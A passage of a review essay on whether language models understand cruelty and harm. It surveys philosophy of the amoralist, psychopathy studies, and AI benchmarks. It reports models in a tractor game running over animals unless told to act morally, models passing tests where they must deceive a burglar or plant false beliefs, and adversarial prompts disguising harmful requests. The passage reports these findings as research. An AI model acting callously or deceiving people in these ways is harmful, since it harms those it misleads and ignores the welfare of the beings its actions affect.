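In philosophy, an amoralist is someone who makes moral judgements but is not moved by them. Internalists about moral motivation deny that a complete amoralist is possible, because they think anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least slightly motivated not to do it. Many make exceptions for people who are depressed or irrational. If the older boy said, "I know it's cruel," and felt no reluctance, internalists would doubt that he meant it.

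Externalists hold that a moral judgement motivates only people who also want to avoid doing wrong. David Brink, an externalist, argued that we can easily imagine an amoralist, and that a theory that rules him out must be mistaken. Hare had already suggested a reply, that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. When he says that a lie was wrong, he means only that it is the sort of thing people call wrong.

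Michael Smith, an internalist, compared the amoralist to someone like Rodogno's blind woman, who names colours correctly with the help of a device. Her accuracy doesn't settle whether she has colour concepts, and Smith thought the amoralist's accuracy couldn't settle whether he makes real moral judgements. This seems fair, but it means internalists need some other reason to deny that he makes them.

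Smith based an argument for this view on how good people change their minds. If a friend convinces a good person that boiling lobsters alive is cruel, she normally becomes reluctant to do it. An externalist can say that she wants to do what is right and has just learned what that is. Smith objected that a good person cares about the lobster itself, and that someone moved only by the wish to be moral has made a fetish of morality. That is probably too harsh, because people who are unsure what to do often rely on this wish. But caring about the victim and caring about being good are different motives, and a person can have one without the other.

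If internalists are right, a model with no motivations makes no sincere moral judgements. It could still know what people call cruel and why, as an anthropologist does. The disagreement would then be about whether to call this knowledge a moral judgement.

### Understanding why, and understanding what to do

An amoralist could also have moral understanding in Alison Hills's sense, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, because none of the six abilities on her list involves caring. Semler borrowed this list. Dishaw argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) that it therefore leaves something out.

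His main example is a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise the price. The manager knows this would be wrong and can explain why: he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see this as a reason against the plan. He asks who says he has to justify himself, concludes that he should maximise his profits, and goes ahead.

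Dishaw argues that the manager makes a mistake in his thinking, against the possible objection that he understands perfectly well and just doesn't care. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway because the money is too tempting. The weak-willed manager's thinking is sound, and only his motivation fails. The original manager never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price. Dishaw infers that Hills's account misses a kind of moral understanding, which is grasping how a fact bears on what to do.

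On his account, a person who has this practical understanding regards the fact as important and tends to use it correctly when deciding how to act, even if she can't explain why it matters. Dishaw describes a journalist, Anna, who is about to leave for a war zone and wonders whether to lie to her parents about it. She counts their worry as a reason to lie and the dishonesty as a reason not to. Even if she makes the wrong decision, she has understood a good deal about her situation. Her colleague Xavier can explain why it is wrong to make people anxious, but he may be so excited about the trip that it never occurs to him that his own parents will worry.

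The older boy can explain why his lie will hurt. If he is enjoying himself, he treats his brother's misery as a reason to tell the lie, and Dishaw would presumably say that he has misunderstood something. But some cruel people seem to understand the reason against what they do very well, and that is partly why they enjoy it. They may be more like the weak-willed manager, who knows that he shouldn't act as he does. So even if Dishaw is right, cruelty doesn't always involve a failure to understand.

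Dishaw's account suggests a different way to test language models. Asking a model to explain why the lie was cruel tests the understanding that Hills describes. To test the kind Dishaw adds, researchers have to give the model a decision in which someone could get hurt and see whether it takes the possible harm into account.

### Psychopathy

A person with psychopathy may be the nearest thing to a real amoralist. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who were charming, intelligent and free of delusions, but who lied easily and showed no remorse or shame. They could talk sensibly about right and wrong, but Cleckley believed the words meant almost nothing to them. He compared such a patient to a colour-blind man who can repeat what others say about colours but cannot realise that he doesn't understand them.

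In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this idea using the difference between moral rules and conventions. Children learn early that a teacher's permission makes it fine to talk in class but not to hit someone. Blair gave stories about misbehaving schoolchildren to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders made the distinction, but the psychopaths as a group did not.

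The psychopaths in Blair's study said that breaking a convention would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair had expected the opposite, that they would treat hitting as a mere breach of convention. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that these men, who hoped to be released, wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. If so, they may have known the difference between hitting someone and breaking a convention, and hidden it.

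In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) repeated the test with 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They had participants sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, a forced-choice format meant to leave less room for trying to make a good impression. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. Some individual components of psychopathy helped explain performance, as did factors unrelated to psychopathy.

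This study is a good reason to distrust Blair's result, because it had more than five times as many participants and a better design, but it doesn't prove that psychopathy has no effect on moral judgement. In a study of 20 psychopathic and 25 other prisoners, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that the psychopaths considered it more permissible to harm someone by accident. They suggest that the psychopaths gave less weight to the victim's experience. They note that many researchers instead see a "puzzling dissociation" between psychopaths' normal moral knowledge and their immoral behaviour.

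The psychopaths' answer isn't obviously wrong, so it isn't clear evidence that people who don't care make mistakes about morality. If the older boy honestly misheard his parents, his brother's tears are a poor reason to blame him. Concern for victims may make people's judgements harsher without making them more accurate.

The research on psychopathy suggests that people can know a lot about what is wrong while caring very little. But it is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. Psychopaths have been hurt and have wanted things, so they can draw on their own experience to work out what others mind. They also grew up among people who cried and got angry with them. And psychopathy comes in degrees, so the prisoners in these studies probably cared about other people at least a little.

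Psychiatrists infer that a psychopath lacks concern partly from years of callous behaviour. Chat assistants usually behave considerately, but developers train them to, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they care. However, researchers can adjust callous traits inside a model, and they can give it the same decision hundreds of times while changing a few words.

### Animals in the path of a tractor

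*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a farming game. A language model directs two tractors that are harvesting corn. The tractors steer themselves, but when something is in the way, they stop and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve around it, or leave the pasture, which uses more fuel. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel, but about a fifth of the time it uses none. The tractors start with more than enough fuel to harvest the whole field without hitting anything.

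The obstacles are rocks, hay bales and animals, including pigs, ducks and opossums. Driving over an animal or a bale has no penalty, while hitting a rock uses up 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood how the game worked and chose to hit the animals they hit.

Each model played 30 shifts with each of two briefings. Both told the model that it would be scored on crops and teamwork and should act as though the shift were real. One briefing added morality as a third score, without defining the word, and asked the model to behave as it judged a moral agent should. Neither briefing mentioned animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

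| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With the moral instruction, the ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of the animals. Its results without the instruction aren't comparable, because it ran with almost no reasoning.

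The moral instruction had much less effect when a model couldn't reason, meaning write text to itself before answering. The two models at the bottom of the table can't reason, and the instruction barely affected them. When the researchers turned reasoning off but kept the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 5.4% to 60.9%. Without the instruction, turning reasoning off added at most 8 percentage points, since the rates were already above 90%. The models apparently needed to reason to get from "act morally" to "don't run over the pig", and they rarely reached that conclusion by reasoning without the instruction.

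Haiku 4.5 reasoned very differently with the instruction than without it. With it, the model wrote that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would spend 2 units of fuel to avoid harming it. Without it, the model wrote that the same pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek V3.1, also without the instruction, raised the question of whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the briefing didn't mention a penalty, and drove on.

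### A concept without concern, or concern that needs prompting

Nobody had told these models that morality includes sparing animals, but most of those that could reason worked it out. So they had the relevant concept, at least in the sense that they could apply it. In Dishaw's terms, Haiku without the moral instruction resembles Xavier, who knows why it is wrong to cause distress but doesn't think of it at the time. DeepSeek is closer to the hedge fund manager, because it did think of the animals but considered only the practical drawbacks of hitting them.

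One explanation is that the models have the concept of cruelty but don't care about it. The best evidence is that, without the moral instruction, three models drove over every animal they met, even though about a fifth of the detours had no drawback. Even a slight preference for keeping a pig alive should have led them to take those detours. Regan would call a farmhand who did this cruel, in the sense that involves indifference.

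Even the models that spared animals may not have been thinking of the animals' welfare. Brazilek and colleagues observe that in the reasoning they quote, the models started from what a moral agent would do, or from the score, and then reasoned to the animal. Smith called this motive a fetish. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol was just as careful with hay bales, sparing 99% of them, but without it the model flattened 99%. All nine models also spared farm animals more often than wild ones, which suggests some of their care was for the farmer's property.

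The other explanation is that the models have some concern but need to be reminded of it. People's concern also depends on the situation. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway and groaning. About 63% of those who weren't in a hurry offered to help, compared with 10% of those who were late. This result isn't usually taken to show that the late students were amoralists. It may also matter that no real pig was at risk, since many people who love animals run them over in video games. Several models described the task as a game, but this didn't predict which models killed more.

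Once reminded, some models swerved to spare animals despite a penalty. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of the animals when the researchers raised the penalty for swerving to 8 units. Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the penalty and hit 17% of the animals when it was 1 unit and 38.7% when it was 8. Someone who cared moderately about animals might behave like this, but so might someone weighing one score against another.

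Even if a model needs a reminder to show concern, that concern should survive some distraction, and in two models it mostly didn't. The full briefing included four points about driving the tractor that didn't mention animals. When the researchers removed them, Sonnet 5's killing rate fell from about 18% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Replacing the points with irrelevant text of the same length didn't raise the rates again. Brazilek and colleagues think the operating instructions led the models to answer as a machine operator rather than as a moral agent.

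If that is right, the models were playing whichever character the briefing suggested, and the concern belonged to the character. This fits the results better than the idea of a forgetful but caring agent, although it doesn't explain why Terra and Sol stayed near zero under both versions of the moral briefing. It also makes the models look a lot like Williams's anthropologist, who can reason as the villagers do for as long as she needs to. A philosopher who thinks that understanding cruelty requires caring about it can reply that this is why the anthropologist doesn't fully understand the villagers' word. But then what she lacks affects only what she does when nobody has asked her to think like a villager, not how well she applies or explains the word.

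## How accurately models recognise and explain harm

Most of the models that could reason in HarvestBench worked out that acting morally meant steering round a pig. This might be because they understand what harm is, or because their training data often described good people as kind to animals. This is the facsimile problem, and one way to approach it is to reword the cases. If the words that usually go with cruelty are missing, a model that has the concept should still identify the suffering and the intention behind it, while one that imitates what people have written about cruelty should do worse.

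### Cases without the moral words

Most published test cases do part of the work for the model. Kilov and colleagues call this "pre-highlighting". The writer leaves out anything irrelevant to the moral question, describes the rest with words like "steal" and "lie", and often ends by asking what someone should do. The story of the two brothers has had most of these features so far. Without them, it might go like this:

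Dan got in from football and left his boots on the mat. His mother had rung at four to say the vet was keeping Biscuit until morning. Joe asked where Biscuit was. "They've given him to some people in Leeds," Dan said. "It was after that thing with the shoes." Joe went and sat in the dog's basket. Dan poured himself some cereal and ate it in the doorway, facing the basket.

The story doesn't explicitly mention lying, crying or cruelty. A reader has to infer them by connecting the phone call with what Dan says and noticing where he chooses to eat.

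Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what information is missing. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or early 2025. In their first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from earlier research. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and said which was better on each ability.

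The researchers used these comparisons to give each model a score *β*, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>). GPT-4o had the highest score for picking out relevant features, 0.33, so assessors would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Three other models also beat people on this ability, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five.

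The second experiment used 12 new cases, without morally loaded language and with irrelevant details added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for picking out relevant features, which means assessors would prefer its answer to a person's only about 41% of the time, compared with 53% in the first experiment. Gemini and DeepSeek also did worse than people, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama did about as well. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing the features, but all six models matched people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

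One would expect roughly this result from models that had learned to discuss moral problems better than to find them. But the drop was modest, and half of the models maintained their performance. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers collected several for each case and used the best. The second experiment added professional philosophers, who did no better than the public. Unlike the old cases, the new ones were unpublished, and they also had fewer moral words and more clutter, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop.

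*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that general-purpose models missed moral content that classifiers trained for the task detected. The general-purpose models needed explicit instructions to look for more of it.

### Newer models and irrelevant details

A later study by some of the same researchers is more favourable. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then did the same for versions with added noise (a short unrelated story, scattered irrelevant details, or an old chat about something else). If a model is responding to what matters morally, its two lists should be much the same.

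To compare two lists, the researchers used another model to convert each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They matched each feature on one list to the closest feature on the other by cosine similarity, then averaged the similarities. The averages were between 0.57 and 0.69 for unrelated cases, depending on the model, and between 0.80 and 0.86 for the same case with and without noise. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently did not change their content much. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored about as low as unrelated cases in several conditions, so the method can detect failures.

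Besides testing different models, the later study kept the moral wording. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and the researchers favoured those whose vocabulary most clearly signalled the intended moral concern. They also told GPT-5.4 to add irrelevant details without changing the existing words. A version of the dog story made this way would add the paint but keep the statements that the older boy lied and his brother cried. The study is good evidence that recent models are hard to distract, but it doesn't show that they would recognise Dan's cruelty from where he ate his cereal.

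It also compares each model with itself instead of with people. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, stable answers needn't be good ones, and a model that missed the same fact both times would look reliable. An average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the dog story, and the noise makes it drop only the fact that the older boy knew where the dog was, which the model needs to tell a lie from a mistake. If the other nine features still match at 0.86 and the tenth at 0.6, the average is about 0.83, which looks stable.

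Irrelevant text can also change a model's verdict when the facts of the case stay the same. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models and GPT-4.1 by putting short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the right action. Neutral stories lowered the figure by at least 20 points, so most of the drop had little to do with the unpleasantness.

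Kilov and colleagues found that the same stories had much less effect, but their models could reason before answering and were mostly far stronger. Shaw and colleagues instead read the choice directly from the probabilities of the model's first few tokens in most of their tests. Reasoning made a large difference in HarvestBench, so it may explain part of the improvement.

Models have also changed their answers when only the form of the question changed. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change which one a model chose, according to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant the opposite.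 In both cases, the answers clearly depended on something other than the concept of harm. The problem may be fixable, since Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that simple changes to the prompt made models' moral judgements more stable when the wording varied.

### What models know and what they mention

A model that leaves something out of an answer may still know it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, investigated this using dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should make. Earlier researchers had scored models' free answers against these lists, with unimpressive results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write such lists themselves, and an automated judge checked how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered.

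| Model | Score for free answers (%) | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than their free answers suggest. They find that 44% of the philosophers' points broke the project's rule that each point should be general. Rewriting those points raised the scores of free answers by 18.4 percentage points on average.

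A good answer needn't mention everything its author knows, but Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Even small models may know most of what matters in these dilemmas, or a long list of standard considerations, such as honesty, consent and the effect on the family, may include most of what a philosopher would write about almost any dilemma. An imitator could produce such a list. Free answers separate the strong models from the weak ones much more clearly, probably because a writer has to decide which considerations matter in each case.

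### Typical and untypical cruelty

People treat some members of a category as better examples of it than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and torturing a prisoner is a more typical act of cruelty than leaving a patient's call bell just out of reach. According to prototype theory, people organise concepts around typical examples and classify new cases by their resemblance to those examples.

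Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, examined how 23 language models represent moral categories. The models' representations often failed to separate opposed categories, or to reflect that people see some examples of a category as more typical than others. Larger models and models given more training to align them with human values had the same problem.

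This can be reconciled with the work of Yu and colleagues, who found directions for five kinds of moral concern in every base model they examined. A direction that distinguishes texts about care and harm from other texts needn't put kindness and cruelty at opposite ends. Finding one useful direction is also easier than showing that the whole pattern of activity is organised like human judgements. A model could contain the information needed to tell a cruel act from a kind one and still represent the two as very similar because both involve a nurse and a patient.

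Li and colleagues then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgements. Standard training on the answers taught the models to give the intended judgements but barely changed how they organised moral categories. It also made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. The other method left the answers untrained and directly adjusted the models' internal representations so that the similarities between them matched human categories. This improved explicit judgements less but made models of various sizes consistently harder to fool. In related work, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) rearranged moral features inside Qwen3-8B, and the altered model won 75% of paired comparisons on a set of adversarial prompts.

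In this case, models learned right answers that didn't carry over to unfamiliar wording, as the sceptics would predict. The comparison also suggests that this failure can be avoided, since the same human judgements produced more reliable behaviour when researchers used them differently. The failures may not all have been failures of recognition. A model that helps with a disguised request may have missed the harm, or detected it and helped anyway. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on closed models because it requires access to the models' activations.

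### Mature reasons and the choices that go with them

A model might find the right considerations and still not use them to decide. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People judge acts by punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, by other people's expectations and law and order at the middle stages, and by universal principles at the top. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and people have to say whether he should steal it.

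Kasat and colleagues gave six well-known moral dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Other language models assigned each answer to a stage of moral development. About 86% of the answers were at the top two stages, compared with only about 20% of people's answers. The smallest models also scored high, and asking a model to reason step by step or answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without giving them the underlying reasoning.

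The high scores alone are weak evidence for this. Developers reward assistants for considering everyone's rights and welfare, which is what Kohlberg's top stages describe, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may therefore be circular. They also treat the similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that models ignore the details of each problem. But a philosopher who appealed to principles in all six dilemmas would also get similar scores, even if her reasons in a lifeboat case had nothing in common with her reasons in a case about a broken promise.

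A mismatch between reasons and choices would be better evidence. Most models' reasons and choices were broadly consistent, but some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave top-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of the third or fourth stage. However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone can argue from universal principles that Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than property, or that he shouldn't, because other patients have an equal claim to it. So a model that gives top-stage reasons for a choice considered typical of a lower stage hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

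Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer goes with the wrong action. In the dog story, an assistant could write eloquently about respecting the brothers' autonomy and letting them work things out, when the younger boy needs someone to tell him where the dog is. The mismatch was smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, so it may shrink as models improve. The studies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had those models list moral considerations, which doesn't show whether the models would base their choices on those considerations.

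### Condemning acts that harm nobody

Another way to tell whether a model understands harm or is only imitating is to ask it about acts that people condemn even though nobody seems to get hurt. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people said this was wrong, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and held to their judgment even after they ran out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In a similar story, a family eats their dog after a car has killed it.

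*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 judged stories like these similarly to people, but slightly more leniently. How wrong they rated an act depended on how much it would "bother" someone, not on how much harm they thought it did. People's judgements follow the same pattern, which psychologists have taken as a sign that feelings drive those judgements.

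A model that had only a principle against harm would have called these acts harmless and raised no other objection. The models had evidently learned something closer to what people say, including a pattern that few people would defend as a principle. This is evidence that the models imitate people, but it is weaker than it first appears. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* reports three studies in which people tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, and it puts the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero once this disbelief is taken into account. If people do have reasons for their verdicts, a model may have learned those reasons too. The models' verdicts also don't show that they confuse disgusting acts with cruel ones, since someone can think it wrong to eat a dead pet dog while knowing that the dog felt nothing.

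In a second experiment, GPT-5 acted as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped people do them, and it always refused requests with an openly malicious purpose. The study treats this as a troubling gap between judgement and action, like the one in HarvestBench. But the acts were meant to be harmless, and people often help others do things they disapprove of. A florist may do the flowers for a wedding they think is a mistake. GPT-5's refusals suggest that it distinguished intended harm from bad taste, as someone who understood harm would. Later GPT models have taken tests such as HarvestBench, which covers harm rather than harmless taboos.

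### Quoting a cruel remark

The boys' mother might later tell her sister, "He told him we'd given the dog away because of him. I was horrified." Her first sentence repeats nearly everything that was cruel in the original, but she isn't being cruel. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. The older boy used the sentence to hurt his brother, while his mother mentions it to condemn it. Anyone who understands cruelty should easily see the difference, but a system that only detects cruel-sounding words will miss it.

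The difference between using words and quoting them matters for content moderation, where companies increasingly use language models. People who answer hateful posts often quote them first. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language models of the time confused use with mention often enough to flag some of these replies as hateful or as misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. A short explanation couldn't have given the models a concept of quotation they entirely lacked, so they probably had some ability to tell use from mention but didn't apply it by default.

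Some models still relied heavily on keywords a year later. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM judged whether sentences were demeaning to autistic people. The human judges considered who was speaking, what they meant and how autistic people might be affected. The models often flagged sentences that contained suspicious words and missed harmful stereotypes that contained none. When one writer compared talking to non-autistic people to playing chess with a colour she couldn't see, only Gemma-2 recognised the figure of speech.

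All four models are small or medium-sized, and much stronger ones have since overtaken them, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current assistants would do. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had similar difficulty when Kilov and colleagues removed the moral language from their cases. In both studies, models did worse when they couldn't rely on the wording alone.

Quotation marks aren't a reliable sign of innocence either, because, as the 2024 study warns, people can use quotation to hide what they mean. If the older boy had said, "I'm only telling you what Mum said: 'This is all Joe's fault,'" he would have been quoting, or pretending to, and the remark would have hurt at least as much. To judge it correctly, a model has to infer what he wants his brother to believe.

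## Whether models track false beliefs, and whether they can lie

Anyone who follows the older boy's lie has to keep several things apart:

- The dog is at the vet until morning.
- The older boy believes that the dog is at the vet.
- He wants his brother to believe that their parents have given the dog away because of him.
- The younger boy comes to believe this.

A reader who confuses the younger boy's belief with the facts will think the dog has gone, and one who confuses it with his brother's belief will take the lie for a mistake. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner linked it to deception in 1983, on the grounds that a deceiver has to treat another person's mistaken belief as a step in his own plan.

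Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. The older boy thinks that his brother believes him, which is a second-order belief. If a neighbour has warned the younger boy to expect a trick, the older boy has to work out what his brother now believes about him, or the lie will fail.

### False-belief tests

In Wimmer and Perner's test, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. Children then say where Maxi will look. The right answer is the blue cupboard, so a child who says where the chocolate is now will get it wrong. Children usually learn to answer correctly between four and six. Other tests use a misleading container, such as a crayon box full of sweets, and the question is what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

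In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) tested ten language models on new tasks of both kinds. In one, "you" are in a house with a visitor who wants to see a very expensive object, and you point him to the wrong room. The task is to predict where he will look. In the second-order version, someone has warned the visitor that you plan to trick him.

In other tasks, the models had to deceive someone. A burglar replaced the visitor, and the model, told that it wanted to stop him, chose which room to point to. If the burglar expects a trick, the model has to tell the truth to deceive him, because he will go to the other room. The table gives the percentage of successful answers, where guessing would give about 50%.

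| Task | ChatGPT, pointing to a room | ChatGPT, labelling a box | GPT-4, pointing to a room | GPT-4, labelling a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a trusting person will do | 98.8 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Predict what a forewarned person will do | 85.8 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Deceive a trusting burglar | 89.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Deceive a burglar who expects a trick | 5.8 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 62.1 |

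Earlier models mostly scored near chance. BLOOM averaged 55% on the prediction tasks, and GPT-2 XL averaged 50% on the deception tasks. ChatGPT scored below chance with the suspicious burglar because it nearly always pointed him to the wrong room, as if he were the trusting one, although it could usually predict what a forewarned person would do.

When Hagendorff told GPT-4 to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, its success at misdirecting the suspicious burglar rose from 12% to 70%. ChatGPT didn't improve. Both models still sometimes lost track of which object was in which room, an error about the facts rather than about anyone's beliefs.

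### Rewordings and harder tests

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5 fail a false-belief test it had previously passed. In the original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would think it contained chocolate. But it still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, and 98% when Sam couldn't read.

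In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Both men then go out and come back. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself. The same mistake in the dog story would be to say that the older boy thinks the dog has gone.

Ullman argues against averaging such failures into an overall score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

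In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent bag knows what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, spelling out such inferences removed many of the errors. This explains the bag story well, but it doesn't fit Mark's case, where the model only had to know that people remember where they put a cat.

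GPT-3.5's mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but later results were mixed too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT models with 1,907 people in 2024 and found GPT-4 at least as good as people at identifying false beliefs and misdirection. That year, Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for difficult stories about people entering rooms, moving things and telling each other about it. GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time on some sets of these stories.

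Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, adapted that program to test whether models could create beliefs as well as report them. A model received a goal, such as making Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. The model could move people and objects but couldn't tell her anything. It could let her see the machine in the kitchen, send her out and then move the machine. The older boy could do something similar by hiding the dog's basket and lead while his brother was upstairs.

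For each of the 440 tasks with at least one false belief, the researchers also wrote a version in which the model only had to answer questions about who believed what.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |

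Like ChatGPT in 2023, most of these models could follow a deception much more reliably than they could plan one. GPT-5 did both about equally well and beat the 40 human participants, whose performance was closest to Sonnet 4.5's. But GPT-5 was less consistent than the participants when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a wedding, so its ability may be less general than theirs. Current models have improved since GPT-5 and would probably do better.

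*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models still do substantially worse than people on harder tests, which have more characters and longer chains of events, but that their scores rise a great deal when a separate program tracks the events. As in Hagendorff's study, some apparent failures to understand beliefs were failures to remember where things were.

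### How models keep beliefs and facts apart

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment on two small models in which probes could separately read what a story's main character believed and what was true. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their answers, including on kinds of belief task the probes weren't trained on. The models therefore represented the character's beliefs and the truth separately, and used these representations to answer.

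*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a model tracks characters' beliefs. The model attaches internal identifiers to the pieces of a story. When asked a question, it looks back for the identifier for the relevant character and object, and retrieves the matching state. If one character can see what another does, a further lookback updates the observer's beliefs to include the change.

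*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), the newest study, examines attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one pair of stories, Alice either sees or misses a food truck moving to another street. For every head in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, the researchers copied the head's output from one story into the other and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In both models, one group of heads tracked whether Alice's belief was out of date, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the street's name.

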